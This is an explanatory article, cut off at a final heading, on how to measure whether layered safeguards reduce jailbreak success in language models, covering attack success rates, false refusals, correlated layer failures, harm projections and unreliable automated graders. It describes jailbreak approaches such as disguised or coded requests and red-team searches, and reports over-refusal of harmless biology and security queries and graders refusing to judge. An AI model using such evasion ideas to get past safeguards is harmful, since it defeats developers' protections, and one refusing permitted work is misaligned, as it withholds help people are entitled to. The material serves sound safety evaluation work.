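# Testing whether layered safeguards reduce jailbreak success

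## Jailbreaks, layered safeguards and the attack success rate

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in reply to text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. A **jailbreak** is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that some jailbreaks bury the request in a very long prompt and others change only its style. No developer has found a way to prevent all jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its most capable models, that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model.

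Many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour. A **universal jailbreak** is a single strategy that works on most or all of the harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can reuse it instead of starting again with each request. The threshold varies by test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires a universal jailbreak to work on a majority of the target queries in a domain, whereas an earlier Anthropic bug bounty required detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden queries.

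Every safeguard fails sometimes, so developers use several together, an approach called "defense in depth". Each safeguard is a **layer**, and all the layers deployed together around a model make up the **stack**. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, observe that developers rarely state the reasoning, which is that if one detector misses an attack, another may catch it.

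### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to produce a nerve agent and disguises the question as a scene from a novel. In a full stack of safeguards, an **input classifier** checks the message first. This is a smaller AI system that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. It gives the message a score, and the system blocks the message if the score is above a threshold the developer chose. Anthropic trained its 2025 classifiers on synthetic examples, which Claude helped generate from a written list of allowed and disallowed content. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

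If the score stays below the threshold, the message reaches the model, which may decline to answer because of its **refusal training**. If the model starts to answer, a **probe** can check the exchange for harm. As the model generates text, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that hold its intermediate results. A probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a harmfulness score. It adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In Cunningham and colleagues' system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted sum of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The probe can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because it only sends exchanges to the classifier and doesn't refuse them itself.

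An **output classifier** checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. An answer in coded language may seem harmless when a classifier checks it without the question, so Cunningham and colleagues moved to an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt. Instead of simply refusing a blocked request, a developer can send it to a less capable model, as Anthropic does for Fable 5.

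In the last layer, developers search stored traffic for patterns of misuse after conversations end, and can restrict the accounts behind them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layered safeguards of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. They combine trained refusals with classifiers, some of which read activations, and with offline detection and disruption of threats. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Anthropic adds access controls, which limit who can use a model or a capability.

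Not every product has all of these layers, and the order can vary. An attacker must get past the blocking layers within one exchange, but account monitoring takes effect over days and many attempts, so a test that sends single prompts to a model and records the replies leaves out account monitoring.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is the **attack success rate**, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), produced for an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, defines it as the number of responses that violate the benchmark's standard divided by the total number of responses evaluated.

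Many studies divide the number of successes by the number of behaviours instead of the number of attempts. A **behaviour** is one harmful request in a test set. Testers may attempt it many times, and they often count it as a success if any attempt worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the term "attack success rate" misleading in *Comparison requires valid measurement* because the figure is generally the share of attack goals met, not the share of attacks that worked.

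An invented example shows how far the results can diverge. Testers try each of four jailbreak strategies five times on each of ten behaviours, for a total of 200 attempts.

| Strategy | Attempts | Successes | Behaviours obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 6 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| B | 50 | 3 | 3 and 4 |
| C | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 50 | 0 | none |
| All | 200 | 10 | 5 of 10 |

The success rate per attempt is 5%, or 10 out of 200. The rate per behaviour is 50%, because half of the ten harmful requests got past the safeguards at least once. The rate for universal jailbreaks is zero, because no strategy worked on most of the ten requests. All three figures are correct, so a developer could publish the zero and a critic the 50% from the same log.

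The gap between the success rate per attempt and the success rate per behaviour widens with the **query budget**, the number of attempts an attacker is allowed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% success rate per attempt, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Real attempts are seldom independent, and some behaviours are much harder to obtain than others, so the formula illustrates the effect of repeated attempts more than it predicts actual success rates.

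The effect does appear in experiments, however. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B, a small open model, 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, none counted as a success. With 100 answers to each of the same requests, half of the requests yielded at least one success, according to the one of three automated graders that counted the fewest successes.

Comparisons between attack methods can mislead when one method gets more attempts than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two methods on a larger Llama 2 model, where one scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring method sampled 392 responses for each request and kept the most promising one, while the other sampled only one. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

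Some reports use measures other than success rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of its multi-turn tests by attacker budget. At a budget of *n*, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n* attempts. Cunningham and colleagues count "high-risk vulnerabilities" per thousand queries that human testers sent. They defined a vulnerability as an attack that answered more than five of eight target questions in sufficient detail, and found one in about 198,000 attempts. Most of those queries were steps in a search for a working strategy, so the figure measures how hard the search was rather than the chance that a finished jailbreak will work. That chance was high for the one they found.

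### Stating a reduction

A safeguard's effect is the difference between two attack success rates, and it can be expressed in absolute or relative terms. If attacks succeed 40% of the time without the safeguards under test and 4% of the time with them, the rate has fallen by 36 percentage points, or by 90% (tenfold) in relative terms. A fall from 0.4% to 0.04% is also a 90% reduction, but it is only 0.36 percentage points.

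Measuring how much safeguards reduce jailbreak success requires an **undefended baseline**, the success rate of the same attacks on the same model without the safeguards under test. In 2025, Anthropic published results for 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts run against versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers. The success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. This is a drop of 81.6 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 95%, or a ratio of nearly 20 to 1.

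Anthropic reported that the guarded system refused over 95% of the attempts. That figure is 100% minus the 4.4% that succeeded, so it includes the 14% of prompts that the model blocked without the classifiers. It differs from the share of successes that the classifiers removed, although the two are nearly equal here. If the baseline success rate had been 10%, Anthropic could still have reported that over 95% of attempts failed, but the classifiers would have removed only 56% of the successes.

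The word "baseline" also needs checking, because authors use it for other comparisons. In the MLCommons benchmark, it means the same harmful prompts without a jailbreak. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% under attack, averaged over eight open models. This difference measures the effect of the attacks, not the effect of a safeguard. OpenAI compares Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is evidence that refusal training improved between the two releases, but neither model was undefended, so the comparison doesn't provide an estimate of the whole stack's effect.

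The size of the reduction also depends on whether success is counted per attempt or per behaviour. If safeguards cut the success rate from 40% to 4% per attempt, an attacker with 50 independent attempts at each behaviour will still elicit about 87% of behaviours, compared with virtually all of them without the safeguards. The tenfold reduction per attempt becomes a 13% reduction per behaviour. The safeguards are still useful, because the attacker now needs 25 attempts on average instead of two or three, and each extra attempt is another chance for account monitoring to detect the attack.

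Published rates often come with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated from the sample. If testers repeated the whole test many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95% of the repetitions. The interval accounts only for random variation in sampling. Chouldechova and colleagues liken mismatched success rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a flaw that adding more patients would not fix.

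### False refusals

A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. As Maple and colleagues write in their benchmark report, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Any claim about jailbreaks therefore also needs a **false refusal rate**, which is the share of harmless requests that a system blocks or refuses.

If a developer lowers the threshold at which a classifier blocks, the system stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions. Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold for Fable 5, which launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The system switched users with ordinary questions about lab results to a weaker model. An update in August 2026 cut these switches by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), although requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still trigger them.

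A fair comparison of two stacks of safeguards sets both to refuse the same share of ordinary traffic. Before comparing individual classifiers and combinations of them on stored jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues set each to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic over a month. Such averages can understate how often particular users are refused, because most traffic is nowhere near the forbidden topics. A chemistry teacher, for example, may well be refused far more often than 0.05% of the time.

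It also matters that the results for robustness and refusals come from the same system. In Anthropic's 2025 work, 183 people in a bug bounty spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype and found no universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless queries to be practical. A later version reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The bug bounty result and the 0.38-point rise therefore come from different systems.

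### Targets, projections and measured effects

Figures for the strength of a stack of safeguards come in three kinds. A **design target** is an attack success rate, say 1% of attempts, that a developer sets before testing and wants the system to stay under. A **projection** is a rate calculated from other figures, typically the failure rates of separate layers, which people often multiply as if the layers failed independently. A **measured effect** comes from attacking the same model with and without the full stack and comparing the results.

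Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards around a small open model and compared estimates calculated from the individual layers with rates measured on the whole stack. The estimates of attack success were too low wherever the data were precise enough to tell. The estimate of false refusals was also too low, at 60% against a measured 83%. Both errors made the stack look better than it was. This was a laboratory stack with an exceptionally high refusal rate, and commercial systems may behave differently.

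A published reduction in jailbreak success can be measured correctly and still not describe what someone attacking the deployed product will face. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a test is meant to estimate its **estimand**. OpenAI notes that its jailbreak tests of Astra leave out the production safeguards and so cover "one layer of robustness in our safety stack". Anthropic reports that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocks one particular technique in over 99% of cases, but researchers at Amazon had found that technique, and Anthropic already knew about it when it trained the classifier. Someone attacking the deployed product meets every layer at once, but can also switch techniques, try again after each failure and adjust to whatever the system blocks.

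## Design targets and projections made before a test

Design targets and projections both come before any attack on the whole stack, so their value depends on the reasoning behind them.

### Ceilings on harmful answers

xAI (2025), the developer of the chatbot Grok, set a numerical target in the safety framework it issued that December. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The queries came from an internal benchmark of harmless and restricted questions in biology and chemistry, which xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. xAI set no such figure for cyberattacks, where it relied on training and instructing its models to refuse.

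The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI did not specify whether the ceiling applied with or without jailbreaks. This can make a large difference. Without added safeguards, the small model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested gave harmful help on 7% of plain requests and 74% of requests under an optimised attack. It would have narrowly missed a 5% ceiling on plain requests and far exceeded it under attack.

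A limit on the average failure rate also doesn't restrict how the failures are distributed. A system could meet xAI's target by answering each restricted query 4% of the time, or by always answering questions on one topic that makes up 4% of the benchmark and no others. The second system would be much more useful to someone working on that topic.

xAI has since dropped the number. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) commits to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", with a margin of security, and the final decision rests on an overall judgement of the evidence. The company took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

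Anthropic decided against a numerical target for its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that no real-world statistics exist from which to estimate how often AI would help someone build such a weapon. The company instead committed to identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting "significant obstacles" in the way. Outsiders could have compared a measured answer rate with xAI's old ceiling, but no measured rate can show by itself that one of Anthropic's obstacles is insignificant or that a risk is unacceptable.

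### Setting a threshold from the false refusal rate

Developers also set targets for false refusals, which determine the score at which a classifier starts to block. The developer runs the classifier on a large sample of ordinary conversations, nearly all of them harmless, and ranks them by score. If the target is to refuse no more than 0.1% of 100,000 conversations, the developer sets the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. Cunningham and colleagues used that rate for several of Anthropic's systems, and Alotaibi and Ahmed set four of their seven layers to block 1% of 805 general instructions.

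This calculation uses no data on attacks. The threshold determines what share of harmless requests the classifier blocks, and the share of attacks it stops then depends on how those attacks score. In the invented example below, harmless requests score 0 on average, harmful requests in plain words score 4, and disguised harmful requests score 2. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.

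| Permitted false refusal rate | Threshold | Plain harmful requests missed | Disguised harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 5% | 63% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.3% | 24% |

At a false refusal rate of 0.1%, the classifier misses about one in six plain requests and most of the disguised ones. If attackers find a better disguise, their requests will score even lower and more will get through, but the false refusal rate will stay at 0.1%.

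Two of the systems in Cunningham and colleagues' study had the same 0.1% refusal rate on the same collection of conversations. One used separate input and output classifiers, and the other used an exchange classifier. Human testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the second, about half the rate. Two is a small number to base a ratio on, and the systems guarded different Claude models, but the matching refusal rates provided no basis for predicting a difference in either direction. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a larger difference within a single layer. At one fixed threshold, their likelihood filter, which blocks improbable strings of text, stopped every prompt in one type of attack and none in another.

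Test results apply only to the classifier threshold the testers faced. Anthropic warned in its 2025 safeguards report that its deployed classifiers might be less robust than the earlier ones that outside testers had attacked, because the deployed ones were smaller and meant to produce fewer false positives.

Layers also share one limit on false refusals. Suppose two classifiers each refuse 1% of harmless requests, and either one can block. Together they refuse 1% if they flag all the same requests and 2% if they flag none in common. A developer that adds a second classifier and wants to keep the total at 1% may have to raise both blocking thresholds, which will make each classifier miss more attacks than it did alone. A projection that uses the old failure rates would then describe a stricter system than the one the developer ships.

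### The safety margin around Fable 5

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic explained in a June 2026 post that it had set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests the **safety margin**. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a harmful one must be better disguised. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that more users would have requests refused.

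In a follow-up post in July, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as developing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it, are routine for security professionals but would also serve a criminal. Anthropic expects to block these until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.
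- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, help mainly defenders. Anthropic expects to allow many of them, but it still blocks a large fraction, and most of the safety margin lies here.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging code or managing software updates, should pass. Some fall inside the margin anyway.

Widening the margin has the same effect as moving down the rows of the table above. Neither post reports the attack success rate for both a wide and a narrow margin, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the extra refusals added.

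The margin also affects what testers should count as a success. Someone may get past the classifiers and obtain only harmless help. Anthropic calls such jailbreaks minor, and it includes the technique that Amazon's researchers reported because several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. A test that counts every bypass of the classifiers will give a higher attack success rate than one that counts only prohibited uses, even with the same attacks.

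Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology refusals in August 2026. It said it had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from disallowed content, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Unlike raising the threshold, retraining can reduce refusals of harmless requests without missing more attacks, if the classifier gets better at telling them apart. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content. It published a figure for the drop in refusals but none for any change in attack success.

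### Multiplying failure rates

The simplest way to project a stack's failure rate is to multiply the failure rates of its layers. Suppose one layer lets through 10% of attacks and another lets through 20%. If the second layer stops attacks that beat the first as often as it stops attacks in general, it lets through 20% of the remaining 10%, so 2% of all attacks pass both.

That calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite operational guidance that recommends stacking different defences on the grounds that they probably make uncorrelated mistakes. They say that nobody had measured whether this holds for any pair of language-model safeguards before their study.

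A short derivation gives the joint failure rate without the assumption. Let *b*₁ equal 1 when the first layer lets an attack through and 0 when it blocks the attack, and define *b*₂ in the same way for the second layer. The averages of *b*₁ and *b*₂ over all attacks are the failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *b*₁*b*₂ equals 1 only when both layers fail, so its average is the joint failure rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which means that

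joint failure rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + covariance.

The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a quantity that equals 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Substituting gives

joint failure rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

For failure rates of 10% and 20%, the square root is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12. Each increase of 0.1 in the correlation therefore adds 1.2 percentage points to the joint failure rate.

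| Correlation | Attacks that pass both layers | Share of the first layer's misses that the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 2% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.5 raises the joint failure rate to 8%, from the 2% given by multiplying the two layers' failure rates. At 0.67, the maximum for this pair, every attack that beats the first layer also beats the second. The correlation can reach 1 only when both layers have the same failure rate, so Alotaibi and Ahmed caution against comparing correlations directly across pairs of layers.

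The formula is exact, but it holds only when both layers evaluate the same inputs. A developer might have one failure rate from attacks written to beat a classifier and another from attacks written to beat the model's refusal training. Because those rates come from different inputs, putting them into the formula would not give the failure rate of the pair. The order of the layers also matters, because one layer in a deployed stack may alter the prompt before the next receives it. The later layer then gets a different input from the one it was tested on.

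### Why layers fail on the same attacks

Two layers' failures can be correlated even if the layers come from different companies, use different training data and work by different methods. This can happen simply because some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others.

Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are hard to recognise, and each of two layers misses 82% of these and 2% of the rest. Each layer's overall failure rate is then 0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 2% = 10%, and multiplying 10% by 10% gives a projected joint failure rate of 1%. Suppose also that the layers fail independently on any particular request. Both miss 0.82 × 0.82, or 67%, of the hard requests and 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of the rest, so both fail on 6.8% of all requests. The correlation between the layers' failures is 0.64, and it comes entirely from the mix of hard and easy requests.

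With more layers of the same kind, the projection understates the failure rate by a larger factor. For three layers, multiplying the individual failure rates gives 0.1%, but the true rate is 5.5%. For five, the projection is 0.001% and the true rate is 3.7%. The later layers mostly block easy requests that an earlier layer has already stopped. An attacker who learns which requests are hard to block can concentrate on those and would get past two layers 67% of the time.

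Littlewood and Strigini (2004) brought this reasoning from software reliability research to computer security in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*. In experiments, when separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions' failures were strongly correlated. Engineers had hoped the failures would be independent, so that two versions that each failed once in a thousand uses would fail together only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini judge claims of independence "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct".

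Littlewood and Strigini's main security example is a pair of intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for hostile activity. Each system's probability of missing an attack varies from attack to attack. They show that the chance of both systems missing the next attack is the product of the systems' average miss rates plus the covariance between their miss probabilities across attacks. In the example of hard and easy requests, the product is 1% and the covariance adds 5.8 percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini report that the covariance was also far larger than the product in some experiments on software versions.

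Some security specialists object to any use of probability here, because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the attacker may have a plan, but the defender doesn't know which attack will come next or when it will succeed, and probability describes that uncertainty. They accept that deliberate attacks differ from accidents in an important way, because intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. For a stack of safeguards, a failure rate averaged over many different attacks therefore stops being a good guide once someone posts a working jailbreak online.

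### What a correlated layer still adds

When two layers' failures are positively correlated, the second layer helps less than it would if their failure rates could simply be multiplied, but it can still help. Littlewood and Strigini note that programs built from several versions were much more reliable, on average, than single versions, even though the versions' failures were correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly note that a second safeguard lowers the joint failure rate whenever it blocks anything the first lets through.

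The apparent gain from adding a layer depends on which layer is already in place. With failure rates of 10% and 20% and a correlation of 0.5, adding the weaker layer to the stronger one cuts successful attacks from 10% to 8%. Adding the stronger layer to the weaker one cuts them from 20% to 8%. In the example of hard and easy requests, a second layer removes about a third of the successes that remain after the first. That may justify running it, but a developer that had projected a tenfold improvement would have greatly overestimated the gain.

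Designers can also try to make the correlation negative. Littlewood and Strigini recommend "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Suppose half of all attacks disguise the question and half ask for the answer in code. One layer misses 19% of the first type and 1% of the second, and the other layer's rates are reversed, so each misses 10% of attacks overall. If the layers are independent within each type of attack, only 0.19% of attacks get past both, about a fifth of the 1% that multiplying the overall rates would give.

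This is also a reason to measure each layer separately on each type of attack. Two layers can't fail together more often than the better one fails, so the lower of their failure rates on each type is an upper limit on joint failures. In the example of tailored layers, the limit is 1% for both disguised questions and coded answers, and therefore 1% overall, whether or not the layers are independent. If the developer had measured only each layer's overall failure rate of 10%, the limit would have been 10%. The 1% limit assumes that future attacks of each type will resemble those in the test, but attackers can change both their methods and the mix of types.

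Multiplication can also overestimate an attacker's success. The attacker needs a single input that passes every layer, and changes that help it past one layer may make another more likely to catch it. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that such inputs can be much rarer than the layers' separate results suggest, although their own calculated rates were too low. Repeated attempts also change the odds. A developer can't know whether its projection is too high or too low, or by how much, without testing an attack on the assembled stack.

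### From red-team effort to real-world harm

Some projections go beyond the attack success rate to estimate how much harm a model might contribute to. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked through such a projection for a hypothetical developer and AI assistant. A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, they argue that the assistant's safeguards keep the expected harm from misuse by novices below a chosen threshold.

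Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. The developer then pays a red team to attack the safeguards and try to get those requests answered. The developer plots a curve for each team member, showing the total number of requests they have gotten answered over time. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

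Account bans would interrupt the red team's work, so in the main test the developer leaves the accounts open and adds time to a member's total whenever the system would have banned them. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines how much time to add. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the observed times to estimate how long it takes to get any given number of requests past the safeguards.

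An "uplift model" turns that time into harm. In each scenario, the annual risk is

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts to cause large-scale harm each year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates this risk once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant, and the difference is the assistant's contribution.

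The model represents safeguards as a delay. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day to an unprotected assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, getting those requests answered takes an additional *E*(*r*) days, so the novice reaches the same chance of success that much later.

Suppose that 20 people a year each spend 60 days on an attempt, and that a success would cause $1 billion in damage. Each person's chance of success is 0.5% without the assistant and 5% with an unprotected one. Safeguards double the time each request takes, so 60 days with the protected assistant give the same chance of success as 30 days with the unprotected one, which is 1%. The expected annual damage is $100 million with no assistant, $1 billion with the unprotected assistant and $200 million with the protected one. The protected assistant adds $100 million a year to the expected damage.

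Only one of the model's inputs comes directly from attacking the safeguards.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts a year | Expert judgement |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| Time people will spend on an attempt | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, using tests of the model's capabilities |
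| Harmful requests a novice makes per day | Expert judgement, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team test |

The last row also involves judgement. Experts decide whether the requests are representative, and they adjust the time lost to bans to account for illegal methods that a red team can't use.

If the experts in the example had guessed 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the assistant's contribution would double to $200 million, which might cross the developer's threshold even with the same safeguards. The safeguards would still remove 89% of the added risk, because the number of attempts and the damage multiply every scenario equally. A developer can therefore defend a relative reduction with fewer guesses than an absolute level of harm, although the relative figure still depends on the estimated chances of success.

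Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and acknowledge that some are false. The model treats the number of attempts as fixed, for instance, so it leaves out anyone who would try only because a jailbreak had made the task easier. It also assumes that time is the only thing an attacker loses to safeguards, and that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. They recommend choosing values that overstate the risk, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

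Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With numbers they chose for illustration, the risk took three months to rise above the threshold and the developer could respond within one month. The argument works poorly for harms that need only a few answers from the model, because a developer might not react in time. They describe the whole construction as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but consider an uncertain model generally more useful than none.

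Anthropic was more sceptical in its safeguards report of the same month, writing that confident numerical statements about the risk of catastrophe were not yet feasible. It did make a narrower projection, that highly effective universal jailbreaks for the protected models would be publicly available on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days. It reasoned that such jailbreaks are hard to find, that few people have a motive to look for them, and that its bug bounty and outside monitoring would quickly alert it to them. It also expected to fix many of them within one to ten days.

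The public version of the report gives no calculation for this estimate. If each jailbreak stays usable for five days after it becomes public, availability on one day in ten means a new jailbreak every 50 days, and availability on one day in five means a new one every 25 days. Anthropic can check the projection by counting the days on which a working jailbreak was public, as long as its monitoring finds those jailbreaks.

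## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A **grader** decides whether each response counts as a successful attack. The grader may be a person, but in large tests it is usually another language model.

### From a response to a verdict

For each request, testers first write a **rubric** that lists what a useful harmful answer would contain. The grader then scores the response against the rubric. Responses that score at or above a cut-off count as successes, and the rest count as failures.

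Cunningham and colleagues used language models to write the rubrics for their eight questions about weapons and to score the responses. Each response got one point for every criterion it satisfied, and it counted as harmful if it scored at least half as much as an answer from a model without safeguards. The anthrax test in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring guide for a jailbreak bounty programme, uses a weighted checklist with a passing score of 70%.

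Anthropic's cut-off for a successful attack rises with the unprotected model's performance. If that model satisfies 10 criteria, a jailbroken answer must satisfy five to count as a success. If a stronger model satisfies 18, the answer must satisfy nine. An answer that satisfies seven would then no longer count, although it would help an attacker just as much as before.

The choice of cut-off can also change how effective a safeguard appears. In this invented example, a grader scores the responses to ten requests on a scale from 0 to 10.

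| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without safeguards | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Score with safeguards | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same twenty responses support three very different claims:

| Cut-off | Successes without safeguards | Successes with safeguards | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
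| 3 | 9 | 7 | 22% |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 100% |

These safeguards block three requests completely and weaken the other answers, lowering the average score from 7 to 3.3. Every weakened answer counts as a failed attack with a high cut-off, but most still count as successes with a low one. If a developer published all the scores, readers could apply their own cut-offs.

Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of the exchange classifier with the older system also depends on the threshold for success. Testers found vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at a 53% lower rate than in the older system if every strategy that got answers to more than five of the eight questions counts. The rate is only 23% lower if a strategy must get answers to all eight, a threshold met by one strategy against the exchange classifier and four against the older system. Neither percentage is precise,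 because testers found so few vulnerabilities.

### Errors in automated grading

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how reliable their grader was, which few jailbreak studies do. They set it to pick the most probable next word every time, which should make its output repeatable, and compared 6,474 pairs of identical calls. The rubric score differed in 17.6% of the pairs. The verdict differed less often, in 4.7%, because most score changes did not cross the cut-off.

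A grader this unstable may mark an identical response as a success when one safeguard lets it through and as a failure when another does. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran the grader five times on each distinct response and used the majority verdict wherever that response appeared.

The grader also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. Developers train many language models to avoid harmful material, and these models may decline to assess a dangerous answer as well as to write one. A second grader, from a different developer, judged all 240 and found that 167 were successful attacks. The refusals were most common under the study's strongest attack, where counting them as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

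Grader refusals can also distort a comparison. The first grader refused to judge 28 of 300 responses from the undefended model, but none from the model with the most effective safeguard, which had blocked nearly everything. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted refusals as failed attacks, the undefended model's attack success rate would have dropped from 74% to 66%, while the protected model's rate would have stayed at 3%. The safeguard's measured effect would have shrunk from 71 percentage points to 63.

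Even when both graders gave a verdict, they often disagreed. In three samples of 120 responses each, they agreed on 79%, 78% and 87%. Two graders will agree fairly often by chance if most responses deserve the same verdict, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three samples gave values of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.59. In the first, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 68% of responses, so the observed 79% was only about 11 points above chance. On a second model, which refused most requests, the graders agreed on at least 90% of responses in every sample, but kappa was only 0.43 to 0.52. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that grading errors of this size cannot explain a fall from 74% to 3%, although they could matter when comparing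 safeguards with similar attack success rates.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also checked the automated verdicts against human labels. One of the two authors labelled 618 responses without seeing the verdicts or knowing which safeguard had been in place, and marked considerably more attacks as successful than the automated graders did.

| | Author: success | Author: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Automated verdict: success | 342 | 60 |
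| Automated verdict: failure | 152 | 64 |

The automated grading found 342 (69%) of the 494 successes that the author identified. When it labeled a response a success, the author agreed 85% of the time.

These rates don't apply to the whole study, because Alotaibi and Ahmed chose difficult cases. In 341 of the 618 responses, the grader's five judgements had split, and in another 197 it had refused to judge. Only 80 came from the responses on which all five judgements agreed, and the author and the grader still disagreed on about a fifth of them. Repeating a judgement reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct errors that the grader makes consistently on a certain kind of answer.

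The author relabelled 124 responses after a break and gave the same label to 93% of them. This is good consistency, but another annotator might have been stricter about what counts as harmful help and agreed with the grader more often. Using the author's labels where they existed raised the attack success rates by up to 6 points, depending on the safeguard.

### When two success rates are comparable

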